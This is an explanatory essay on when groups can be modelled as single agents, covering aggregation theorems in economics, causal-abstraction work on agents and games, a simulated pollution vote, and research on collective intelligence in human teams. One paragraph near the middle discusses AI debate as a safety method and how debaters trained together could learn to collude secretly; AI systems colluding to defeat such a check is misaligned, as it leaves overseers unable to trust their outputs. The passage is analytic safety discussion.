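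qᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) · yᵢ

where p stands for the prices, yᵢ is the person's income, and b is the same for everyone. If Ann spends 1% of any extra income on tea and Ben spends 3%, the condition fails. Moving £100 from Ann to Ben raises spending on tea by £2, although prices and total income are unchanged. A single consumer with that total income would see no reason to buy anything different.

A weaker result covers more cases. Suppose that how each person divides their spending depends on prices but not on income, and that incomes are fixed. The population then buys exactly what one consumer would buy, but this consumer's preferences depend on who has the money. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, show how to calculate them. If Eᵢ(p) is the least that person i must spend to reach a given level of utility, and wᵢ is i's share of total income,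 then

ln E(p) = Σ wᵢ ln Eᵢ(p)

In the simplest case, Ann always spends 30% of her income on tea and Ben 60%. If Ann has two-thirds of the income, together they act like one person who spends 40% on tea. If they have equal incomes, that person spends 45%. So this market has a utility function, but a tax reform that shifted income between them could change it.

In most markets incomes also depend on prices. When the price of tea rises, tea growers get richer and may drink more tea themselves. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem is about excess demand, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) showed that within a range of prices the market's excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial. Debreu's 1974 version covers any rule for excess demand that meets three conditions: it is continuous, it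 depends only on relative prices, and the total value of what people want to buy equals that of what they want to sell. For any such rule, there is a population of perfectly rational textbook consumers whose combined excess demand follows it at all prices above any positive minimum one chooses.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains the consequences. Rational people in a market may collectively choose bundle x when y was available and later choose y when x was available, which no textbook consumer would do. The market may also have several equilibria, or have one and fail to return to it. Rolf Mantel showed that these outcomes remain possible even if everyone's spending shares are independent of income. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) traces the theorem back to earlier work on whether stable preferences can explain an individual's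 purchases. Asking the same question about a whole market means trying to infer a goal from its behaviour, and the members' rationality doesn't guarantee that the market has one. It may still have one, since the theorem shows only what can happen in some population.

Kirman thought that the representative agent deserved "a decent burial", for four reasons:

- Nothing about rational individuals justifies assuming that their total behaves like one.
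- Even if a representative fits the data, it may react wrongly to a change in policy. If regulators restrict buying shares with borrowed money, only some investors have to change what they do, and the investor who represented the market before may no longer represent it afterwards.
- The representative can prefer situation a to situation b when everyone it represents prefers b. Michael Jerison constructed a numerical example with two people.
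- A representative that does reproduce complicated group behaviour may need very odd preferences. An economist who rejects the model then can't tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one person could stand for everybody.

An, Chang and Kim (2008) give an example of the fourth problem in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* They simulated an economy of households that differ from one another and cannot fully insure themselves, then looked for a single household whose decisions would produce the same totals for employment, consumption and wages. That household's utility function had to be unstable or have the wrong shape, as economists often find with American data.

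Even a group that has a utility function may not have the same kind as its members. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, consider people whose aversion to risking a given fraction of their wealth doesn't change as they get richer. Suppose this aversion is 0.2 for one person and 0.8 for another, and both receive the same reward x. Averaging their utility functions gives an aversion of 0.76 when x is 0.01 and 0.24 when x is 100. The pair's aversion therefore falls as x grows, though neither person's does. Where people consume separately, Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative of the same kind exists only if utility is linear in consumption, which almost no economic model assumes.

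### Committees whose members hold vetoes

The usual argument for expecting a successful system to have a utility function is that others could exploit a system without one. For example, a trader who swaps A for B, B for C, and C plus a penny for A loses a penny each round. But in 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a committee in which every member has a veto can avoid such losses without having a single utility function.

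Suppose two people own a kettle firm that makes one model at a time and changes models only if both owners agree. They value the models as follows.

| Model | First owner | Second owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steel | 1 | 2 |
| Steel with thermometer | 2 | 3 |
| Glass | 3 | 1 |

The firm will switch from plain steel to steel with a thermometer. It won't switch between glass and either steel model in either direction, because one owner always objects. Nobody can lead it round in a circle, since each change it accepts makes both owners better off. (Majority voting among three owners can produce circles, as in other voting paradoxes.)

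But no utility function describes these choices. Suppose two models are equally good whenever the firm refuses to switch between them in either direction. Then glass is as good as plain steel and as good as the thermometer model, so plain steel and the thermometer model must be equally good, and they aren't. The model the firm ends up making depends on the one it started with. Wentworth thought that financial markets work similarly, because every trader can refuse a trade. A market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which can't be inferred from its prices.

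Wentworth has since changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that members with vetoes can gain by making a deal. Suppose the firm is equally likely to start with plain steel or with glass. It is then offered one switch, from plain steel to glass or from glass to the thermometer model. With both vetoes in force, the firm refuses either switch, and the owners get 2 and 1.5 on average. If the owners agree in advance to waive these vetoes, the firm accepts either switch, and they get 2.5 and 2 on average. The firm now ranks the thermometer model above glass and glass above plain steel, so it has a utility function.

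If the firm starts with glass three times in four, waiving both vetoes would make the first owner worse off, with 2.25 instead of 2.5. The owners can fix this by drawing lots so that the first owner's waiver applies only one time in three. The first owner then gets 2.75 instead of 2.5, and the second gets 1.5 instead of 1.25.

This argument is convincing for two owners and one lawyer, but less so for a large market. The traders would have to expect roughly the same offers and be able to hold each other to the deal, and *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that different beliefs could prevent one. It also challenges economists to get rich by arranging the missing contracts if they deny that markets have a representative agent. But arranging contracts among millions of traders might cost more than the contracts are worth, in which case the market would go on without a utility function and nobody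 would be passing up an easy profit.

### Is an as-if optimiser an agent?

The case for calling Pigou's traffic an agent is that it passes some of the tests that agents pass. One function predicts how it will respond to a faster road. The traffic also counteracts interference. When the wide road takes 0.8 hours, a fifth of the drivers use it. If the city persuades a tenth of all drivers to use it always, other drivers take their places on the narrow road, which still carries four fifths of the drivers. The thermostat similarly counteracts interference when someone opens a window. On the interpretivist view, to have a goal is to be predictable in this way, so it doesn't matter that nothing in the traffic represents the function x²/2 + (1 − x).

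Under List's definition, an agent must have states that encode what it wants, so the traffic doesn't qualify. Drivers' phones store travel times, but nothing stores the sum or a preference for making it small. Physicists likewise don't attribute a desire to a soap film, though it minimises its area just as reliably.

The as-if objective also adds little to a mechanical description. If the wide road takes c hours, x²/2 + c(1 − x) equals ½(x − c)² plus a term that doesn't depend on x. Minimising it means bringing x as close to c as possible, and "drivers take the quicker road" predicts the same thing in fewer words. In a city with thousands of roads, the objective saves much calculation, but it still gives the same predictions as assuming that each driver takes the quickest route.

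The two descriptions predict different behaviour when the usual means of reaching the objective fails. When both kettle sellers charge £24, their potential is −12, and it would rise to 0 if both cut their price. An agent that wanted a high potential would cut both prices together. The sellers keep charging £24, because each can change only its own price, and a change by one seller alone lowers the potential. Similarly, adding the link in Braess's paradox would lower the drivers' sum of joining times, but no driver would campaign for it for that reason.

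A thermostat also has only one means, so the difference seems to be one of degree, and some as-if optimisers are more resourceful than traffic. Where selection works on many variants, as when journals select striking results, blocking one questionable practice may let another spread without anyone intending it. Traffic can replace one driver with another but can't do anything that requires two drivers to act together. It also doesn't resist the toll that changes its objective from the sum of joining times to total travel time. An agent that wanted to keep the old sum low would have a reason to oppose the toll, but here the only opposition would come from drivers who don't want to pay.

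## Testing whether a group can be modelled as one agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. This makes precise a test that can be done informally by raising a seller's unit cost or putting a toll on a road and seeing who changes their behaviour. A firm meets the definition if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet it, even though it stops the water as well as any agent could, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

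### Finding the decision and the goal

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and runs left or right over ice, slipping the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Running right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, running left becomes the better choice, again with a 70% chance of getting the cheese. A mouse that learns this and starts running left is choosing its direction to bring about a later outcome.

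The mouse can adapt to a change in the ice only if it has a chance to learn about it. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish a change to a single run, which comes too late for the mouse to adapt, from a change to the rule behind every run. They call the rule that governs a variable its mechanism. The mouse's policy is one mechanism and the slipperiness of the ice is another. The test is whether the policy responds to a change in slipperiness once the mouse has had time to learn.

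Two further checks show what the mouse is after:

- **The goal:** cut off a variable's later effects and see whether the policy still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it ends up, it no longer matters how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in this model, and the mouse does respond to a change in where the cheese usually is.
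- **The decision:** cut off the effects of the choice itself. A mouse that the experimenter always carries to a random square has no reason to respond to anything. If a variable goes on responding even then, the procedure does not count it as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that these checks identify every decision and goal correctly if, among other things, all agents respond optimally and the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable.

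The thermostat, which looked strongly goal-directed when someone opened a window, fails this test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues consider the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent when taken together. They take the same view of most AI systems trained by trial and error, once training has ended. Whether a collective passes the test can therefore depend on whether it is defined to include the engineers who retrain its software.

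In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects that a mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can change or observe it separately from the variable it governs. Another commenter asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author of the paper replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, and that the experiment is useful mainly because someone could run it in principle. The co-author also expects that describing a system more coarsely will not change whether it contains any agency, but may change the number of agents. This is awkward for the study of collectives, where disagreements are usually about the number of agents.

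### The actor-critic puzzle

A common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, combines a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring with an actor that picks the action. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the actor aims for a high prediction by maximising Q(A), the critic's predicted reward for action A. The critic aims for an accurate prediction by maximising −(R − Q(A))², where R is the reward that the action brings.

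Suppose a kettle seller's pricing software works this way, with daily profit as the reward, and the rival charges £20.

| Unit cost | Critic's prediction for £20 | Critic's prediction for £24 | Actor charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £15 | £50 | £27 | £20 |
| £19 | £10 | £15 | £24 |

Neither part maximises profit. The critic would score just as well for accurately predicting a loss, and the actor would charge the less profitable price if the critic's figures were swapped. Yet when the unit cost rises, the pair moves to the more profitable price.

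The AI researcher Paul Christiano noticed that actor-critic systems can mislead a standard method of reading incentives off a causal diagram. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the method implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake by identifying both the critic and the actor as agents, because the critic adapts to how actions lead to rewards and the actor adapts to the critic. Kenton and colleagues also drew a coarser diagram with a single agent that maximises reward, and called it accurate too. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the earlier work gave no argument for this claim, and set out to supply one.

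### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

The argument relies on causal abstraction, which allows a simple causal model to replace a detailed one if both produce the same results under matching interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of a campaign that can run two advertisements to 99 voters in three groups of 33. If the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way, three group totals can replace the 99 votes and still predict who wins, whichever advertisements run. But if somebody bribes the third voter, it isn't clear what change to the group totals would correspond to the bribe.

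Some summaries fail more seriously because they combine things that have different effects. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes how studies of diet and heart disease seemed to contradict each other because they measured total cholesterol. LDL cholesterol is harmful and HDL cholesterol is protective, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart.

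Jørgensen and colleagues apply the idea to causal games, which are causal models in which some variables are decisions and each decision-maker has a utility function. A player responds rationally if, in all circumstances, it adopts a policy that some standard of rationality allows. Their main standard is the best response. In circumstances c, which include the other players' policies, policy s is a best response if

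E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every policy s′

where E[U] is the player's expected utility. An agent is anything that responds rationally to some utility function, and a non-trivial agent must also change its policy in at least some circumstances.

A group counts as a collective agent if a single agent in a simpler game can stand in for it. Unlike List and Pettit's conditions, this does not require the group to hold beliefs. It does require two translations: τ turns outcomes of the detailed game into outcomes of the simple one, and ω does the same for interventions. The simple game is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

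P(τ(V) | y) = P(V\* | ω(y))

where V is what happens in the detailed game and V\* what happens in the simple one. In other words, changing the detailed game and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the change and then running the simple game. If there are several equilibria, the two sets must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible change to the simple game also corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

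### The actor and critic as one agent

For the actor and critic, the simple game leaves out the critic. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to a certain state, and let r₁ be the probability of a reward in that state and r₀ the probability of one otherwise. The critic's prediction for action a is

Q(a) = sₐr₁ + (1 − sₐ)r₀

and the actor takes action 1 if Q(1) is at least as high as Q(0). But Q(a) is also the expected reward from action a. A single agent that maximised reward would therefore make the same choice, whatever the four probabilities are. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent game is a strong abstraction of the original.

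The proof assumes a critic that predicts correctly for both actions. The critic's goal doesn't guarantee this, because its score depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. Suppose the unit cost is £19, and the critic correctly predicts a daily profit of £10 at a price of £20 but wrongly predicts £5 at £24. The actor charges £20, the critic gets a perfect score, and the seller earns £5 a day less than it would at £24. The pair behaves like one profit-seeker only if something keeps the critic accurate about prices the actor isn't charging, such as an occasional trial of the other price. The simple game has no critic, so it also can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic.

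### Why a shared goal is not enough

Giving two players the same utility function does not make them one agent either. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, each player gets 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing otherwise. One agent making both choices would always pick option 1 twice, but two separate players can keep choosing option 0 because neither gains by switching alone.

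The two kettle sellers would have this problem if they pooled their profits. At a unit cost of £15, the pool would earn most if both charged £24. But if both charged £20, either seller would reduce the pool's profit by £3 a day by raising its price alone, so the pair could stay at £20. A one-agent model would predict £24 every time, so it is not an abstraction of this pair.

If each player instead expects the other to make the best response to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, both pick option 1 and the one-agent model becomes exact. Kenton and colleagues' procedure makes the opposite mistake when a human and a robot have the same utility function. It assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge is wrong.

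### When a group cannot be a non-trivial agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency, Proposition 16. Suppose that a simple game is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and that one player in it represents a group. That player is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. Each member of the group has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever policies the others adopt and however the rest of the system works.
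2. The translation into the simple game preserves all the information on which the represented player acts.

The proof compares any two sets of circumstances in the simple game. Because the abstraction is strong, each corresponds to a set of circumstances in the detailed game. The members have the same policies in both of these detailed sets, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The translation preserves that information, so the player that represents them also has the same policy in both sets of circumstances in the simple game. The player therefore never adapts, so it can't be a non-trivial agent.

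The second condition matters because a lossy summary can make a fixed policy look adaptive. Suppose a shop's program charges £20 when a supermarket cuts its price and £24 when a corner shop does, but the simple game records only that some rival has cut its price. If supermarkets start making most of the price cuts, the shop will charge £20 more often and seem to have changed its policy, even though its program is the same.

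Under these conditions, two programs that always copy each other's last price cannot form a non-trivial agent, however long they have both charged £24. The answer is less clear if a program moves to £24 when someone enters a new unit cost. The modeller could say that the program has adapted its policy, or that it is following a fixed policy that takes unit cost as an input. The proposition applies only under the second description, so the modeller still has to decide what counts as a policy, as with the spinal reflex.

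Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could provide assurance about AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate stops being a safeguard if the debaters secretly work together. But debaters that train against each other adapt to each other, so the first condition fails during training. Their policies may be fixed after training, but they could already have learned to collude. If so, they would continue to collude even though the proposition holds and the pair is not a non-trivial agent.

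### Five countries vote on pollution

The proposition covers exact abstractions, but *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore measured how well a one-agent description fits simulated countries. There were five of them, with between 99 and 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country chose a level of pollution q by some voting rule. A citizen's utility was

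aq − bq² − dQ²

where Q is the five countries' total pollution and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The first two terms describe what the citizen gains from the country's own pollution, and the third is the harm from everyone's. The interventions lowered each citizen's a by some amount λ between 0 and 0.1, as a tax or a campaign might.

The simple model treats each country as one agent with the utility function Aq − Bq² − DQ², and assumes that each country responds optimally to the other four. Jørgensen and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of the simulated citizens' votes in 500 interventions not used to fit the model. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. For scale, total pollution is about 8 when calculated country by country with average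 citizens.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Model compared with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments between citizens make honest reporting their best strategy. The sum of functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, so each country exactly matches the agent in the model. The error of 0.062 therefore reflects only imperfect fitting, and this case tests the method rather than the hypothesis.

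Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. The result may not match the choices of one agent with the assumed utility function, so the low error is more informative.

Under the third rule, each country follows the preferences of one citizen drawn at random. The draw matters far more than the interventions do. The ratio a/b, which largely determines how much pollution a citizen wants, can be over three times as high for one citizen as for another in the same country, while an intervention lowers a, which starts between 0.35 and 0.65, by at most 0.1. The model is given the interventions but not the result of the draw, so its best possible prediction is close to an average. It probably did worse than the baseline because it also fitted some of the noise in its training data.

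The one-agent model fails here because it can't predict a country's behaviour from the interventions alone when the country's goals change by lot each time. This failure doesn't show that the countries lack goals. A dictator's utility function has exactly the form that the model assumes for a country, so someone who knew all five names could predict the result perfectly.

### How much of the fit the mapping can produce

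To fit the model, Jørgensen and colleagues needed a way to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in a country's. In the simple model, a country's behaviour depends only on α = A/B and δ = D/B. If every country responds optimally, each one's pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ

One observation of q and Q cannot determine both α and δ. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore assumed that the interventions change only α, which is true under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule but may not be true under the other rules. For the first two rules, they estimated each country's δ from ten interventions that affected only other countries' citizens. For the random dictator, they used an average of the citizens' own values. They then trained a neural network to predict the five values of α from the 1,000 values of λ.

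Rearranging the formula shows how much freedom this gives the network:

α = 2(q + δQ)

For any five pollution levels, some values of α reproduce them exactly. For example, if δ is 0.4 and total pollution is 8, a country that emits 2 has an α of 10.4, and one that emits 1 has an α of 8.4. A flexible enough network could therefore express any deterministic rule that turns interventions into pollution as a change in the countries' preferences.

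The network can also use information about other countries' citizens when it sets a country's utility function. Suppose country A had a strange law that halved its pollution whenever country B taxed its citizens. The network could fit this by representing a tax in B as a change in what A wants. Jørgensen and colleagues' general definition requires each variable in the simple game to depend only on its own counterparts in the detailed one. But the simulation puts all the utility functions into a single variable, so the definition doesn't rule this out. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave further restrictions on the translation to each application. Beckers and Halpern had warned that choosing the translation of interventions separately can hide essential differences between two models.

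Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face the same problem. They test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by training a translation between the two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. They achieved a perfect match even with language models whose weights were random. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses what this means for the philosophical claim that a system carries out a computation.

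Requiring a simple translation doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on the rest of the model. A simple translation can combine this neuron with the part of the model that chooses between "is" and "are", so that interventions make it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. They found similar false matches when testing real models on grammar and two-digit addition.

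The voting network's accuracy on the 500 new interventions shows that it learned a real regularity rather than memorising its training data, which was possible with about 260,000 parameters and only 1,000 training interventions. But the new interventions came from the same distribution as the training ones, and the baseline ignored interventions entirely. Beating that baseline shows that changes in citizens' preferences predict pollution, but a network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might do equally well. MEG has a similar weakness when the observer can search freely for a utility function.

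One step depends on the agent model. If an intervention affects only other countries' citizens, α stays the same, so a plot of a country's pollution against the total should be a straight line with slope −δ. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, this step recovered δ perfectly. For median voting, Jørgensen and colleagues report the final errors in pollution but not how closely the points followed a line.

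A stricter test would let a country's α depend only on the average λ of its own citizens. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, one adjustable slope for each country is then enough for an exact fit. If median voting still fitted well under this restriction, that would be much better evidence that each country acts as one agent. One could then set country B's pollution directly and see whether country A responds as its δ predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues mention questions of this kind as a reason to build such models, but their simulation changes only citizens' preferences.

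### What a real collective would have to supply

The simulation used 1,550 interventions for the first two voting rules, counting those for estimating δ, and kept the same 1,000 citizens throughout. No government could change its taxes that often, and real citizens would age, move and change their minds in the meantime. An online marketplace is a more realistic candidate, because its operator can change the fees of randomly chosen sellers and record every price. It would need at least the following:

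- a list of the members, including software, that stays stable during the test
- changes of known size to individual members' incentives, which the members find out about before they set their policies
- separate changes that affect only outsiders, to show how the group responds to its surroundings
- enough time after each change for behaviour to settle
- some new kinds of intervention, kept back until the model has made its predictions

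A test of whether a group can be modelled as one agent would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for how the members' goals combine into the group's. Groups of AI agents are easier to test, since an experimenter can restart them with the same instructions and change one thing at a time. Even then, their behaviour may not settle. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learning programs can cycle, each adapting to the others' last change, and that their own models describe only equilibria.

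## Measuring the capability of human groups

A group can fail every test for being a single agent and still be very good at its work, and synergy measures don't show how good it is. Psychologists measure the capability of small groups of people more directly, using a method borrowed from intelligence testing. They give many groups the same range of tasks and check whether the groups that do well on one task also do well on the others.

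### How factor analysis works

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave five tasks to 40 groups of three people. Each group thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles called matrices, agreed on a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text under time pressure. The table shows how the groups' scores on these tasks correlated. The last column gives each task's loading, which *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists for this and similar studies.

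| | Brainstorming | Matrices | Moral judgement | Shopping trip | Typing | Loading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainstorming | 1 | | | | | 0.32 |
| Matrices | 0.30 | 1 | | | | 0.73 |
| Moral judgement | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 | | | 0.36 |
| Shopping trip | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1 | | 0.57 |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.69 |

All ten correlations are positive. Factor analysis tries to account for them by supposing that each group has one underlying score, the general factor, on which every task depends to some extent. A task's loading λ is its estimated correlation with that factor. If nothing else links the tasks, the correlation between tasks i and j should be

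rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

The five loadings reproduce the ten correlations fairly well. For matrices and typing, the product of the loadings is 0.73 × 0.69 = 0.50, which matches the observed correlation. The largest error in the table is for brainstorming and typing, where the product is 0.22 and the observed correlation is 0.13.

The square of a task's loading is the share of the variation in that task that the factor accounts for. This share is 53% for matrices, 10% for brainstorming and 31% on average over the five tasks. Woolley and colleagues report 43% because they used a related calculation, which finds the weighted total of the five scores that differs most between groups and also counts variation peculiar to each task. Even if the tasks were unrelated, this total would account for 20% of the variation in a very large sample, and Woolley and colleagues' threshold for ruling out chance corresponds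 to 28%. The figure also depends on the number of tasks. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28, the average here, the total accounts for 42% of the variation with five tasks and 35% with ten.

A general factor summarises the correlations between groups' scores on different tasks, and many things could cause those correlations. The groups might differ in how clever their members are, how well they work together, how fluent they are in English or how hard they try. The factor also only ranks groups against one another. If every group's scores were halved, the correlations would be the same, so a general factor can't show that groups are better than individuals.

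### The collective intelligence factor

Woolley and colleagues followed the first experiment with a second, on 152 groups of two to five people, which brought the total to 699 people in 192 groups. The strongest factor, which they called the collective intelligence factor, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 18% and 20% for the next strongest. It also predicted how well groups did on a harder task at the end, with a correlation of 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for designing a house, garage and pool under strict building rules.

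They then looked for properties of the groups that went with a high score.

| Property of the group | Correlation with the factor |
| --- | --- |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Variation in members' number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people judge what somebody is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Women scored higher on it, which seems to explain most of the effect of having more women in a group. The result for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke. Groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse, but that doesn't mean making everyone speak equally would raise a group's score. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction made no significant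 difference.

Members' intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Intelligence correlated with results on the architectural task at 0.33 for 63 people working alone, while members' average intelligence correlated with group results at 0.18. A gap of that size could easily be chance in samples this small, so the comparison is weak evidence that working in a group makes intelligence less important.

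*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence for the collective intelligence factor. It combines 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, the factor accounted for 44% of the variation on average, and a one-factor model fitted the data extremely well. The factor again predicted performance on tasks outside the test. In a machine-learning analysis, how the group worked together was about twice as important for predicting the factor as members' individual skill, according to a university press release, *Collective intelligence can be predicted and quantified, new study finds* (2021). Social perceptiveness, the mix of members and group size also helped predict it.

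In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley says that "working together" includes how much effort members put in, what strategy they choose, and whether the people who are best at something do most of it. The online platform that runs the tests records members' activity during the tasks. Effort measured this way is likely to predict the score, since a group that types more words in ten minutes is both working harder and doing better at typing. The finding that process matters more than skill would be more convincing if process were measured on different tasks from those used for the score.

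Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) also point out in *High-performing teams* that Riedl and colleagues pooled only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out other researchers' work, most of which conflicts with their findings.

### Are smart groups just groups of smart people?

In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta tested the original claims on three samples of 26, 40 and 40 groups, 312 people in all, and found nearly the opposite. Members' intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, whereas Woolley and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 implies about 2%. Neither the proportion of women nor turn-taking predicted the groups' scores. People who did well on the eyes test tended to be more intelligent, so that test may partly measure intelligence.

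Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta's groups filled in missing letters and solved matrices, both typical intelligence-test items, and scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.64. Woolley and colleagues' groups typed and planned a shopping trip, which are not typical items. But they also solved matrices, and their scores on that task correlated at only 0.19 with members' average intelligence, although the intelligence test used the same kind of puzzle. With 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.13 to 0.47.

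Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of students three kinds of problem with a single right answer. Members' intelligence correlated with the pair's factor score at 0.65 (42% of the variation). After they took intelligence and confidence into account, social sensitivity still predicted the score, even though they replaced the eyes test with a different one, but turn-taking did not. They suggest that intelligence matters more, and social skills less, when a task has a right answer, and that conversation is simpler in pairs than in larger groups. This seems the most plausible reading of the conflicting results, although their experiment included only tasks with a right answer.

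Rowe, Hattie and Hester's meta-analysis compared how well the collective intelligence factor and members' average intelligence predict performance on tasks outside the test. The collective intelligence factor correlated with performance at 0.26 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) across eight samples and 857 groups. Members' average intelligence correlated at 0.06 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.20). Only five samples, with 366 groups, controlled for members' intelligence, so the collective factor's apparent advantage is uncertain. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance put the correlation with members' intelligence at about 0.28, so 0.06 may well be too low. About 80% of the samples were also too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

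Woolley and co-workers reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. The two sides often used different tasks, so the discrepancy needn't mean that anyone did anything wrong. But if the factor depends on one team's set of tasks, it is less general than its name suggests.

### Is the factor an artefact?

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six of the published samples and objected that the factor explains little of the variation on many tasks. Brainstorming and moral judgement in the table above are examples. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups weren't trying.

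Differences in effort alone could produce a general factor. If one group in ten made no effort and scored two standard deviations lower on every task, and scores on different tasks were otherwise unrelated, every pair of tasks would correlate at 0.26, almost the average that Riedl and colleagues found. The general factor from a factor analysis would then separate the groups that tried from the ones that didn't.

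In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) reply that the data don't support this explanation and that Crede and Howardson misread the evidence on weak loadings. Rowe, Hattie and Hester defend the collective factor by comparing it with the general factor of individual intelligence. The collective factor accounts for an average of 30% of the variation in its tasks, while one common standard requires at least half. But the general factor also accounted for only 30% when 85 people took an ordinary intelligence test. Anyone who rejects the collective factor for this reason should be equally doubtful about the individual one.

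The dispute about effort is partly about definitions, because Woolley counts effort as part of a group's collective intelligence. Whether a low score comes from laziness or poor coordination may not matter for predicting how a team will do next week, but it does matter for finding out what the team could do. Similarly, a language model that measures each block only once may be able to build a much taller tower than it does.

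Other critics accept that scores have some structure but find more than one factor. Graf, Gimpel and Barlow, in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, pooled 13 studies of 745 teams. They found that a single factor fitted the data poorly and proposed three separate ones, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks. Their average correlation between types of task was close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with Rowe, Hattie and Hester's finding that 163 of 171 correlations were positive in largely the same studies. The near-zero average is therefore probably a result of how Graf and colleagues combined and adjusted the correlations. They describe their work as unfinished. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors, which resemble acquired knowledge and abstract reasoning in individuals, but they had only 29 groups.

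### Memory, attention and reasoning

The defenders have since moved away from a single factor too. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, report that a model with three factors below a general one fits better than the alternatives. The three correspond to a theory that *Understanding Collective Intelligence* sets out:

- **Collective memory:** members know who knows what, so a question about tax reaches the accountant.
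- **Collective attention:** members coordinate what they work on and when, so two people don't do the same job while a third job waits.
- **Collective reasoning:** members settle on goals and priorities that they are all willing to work for.

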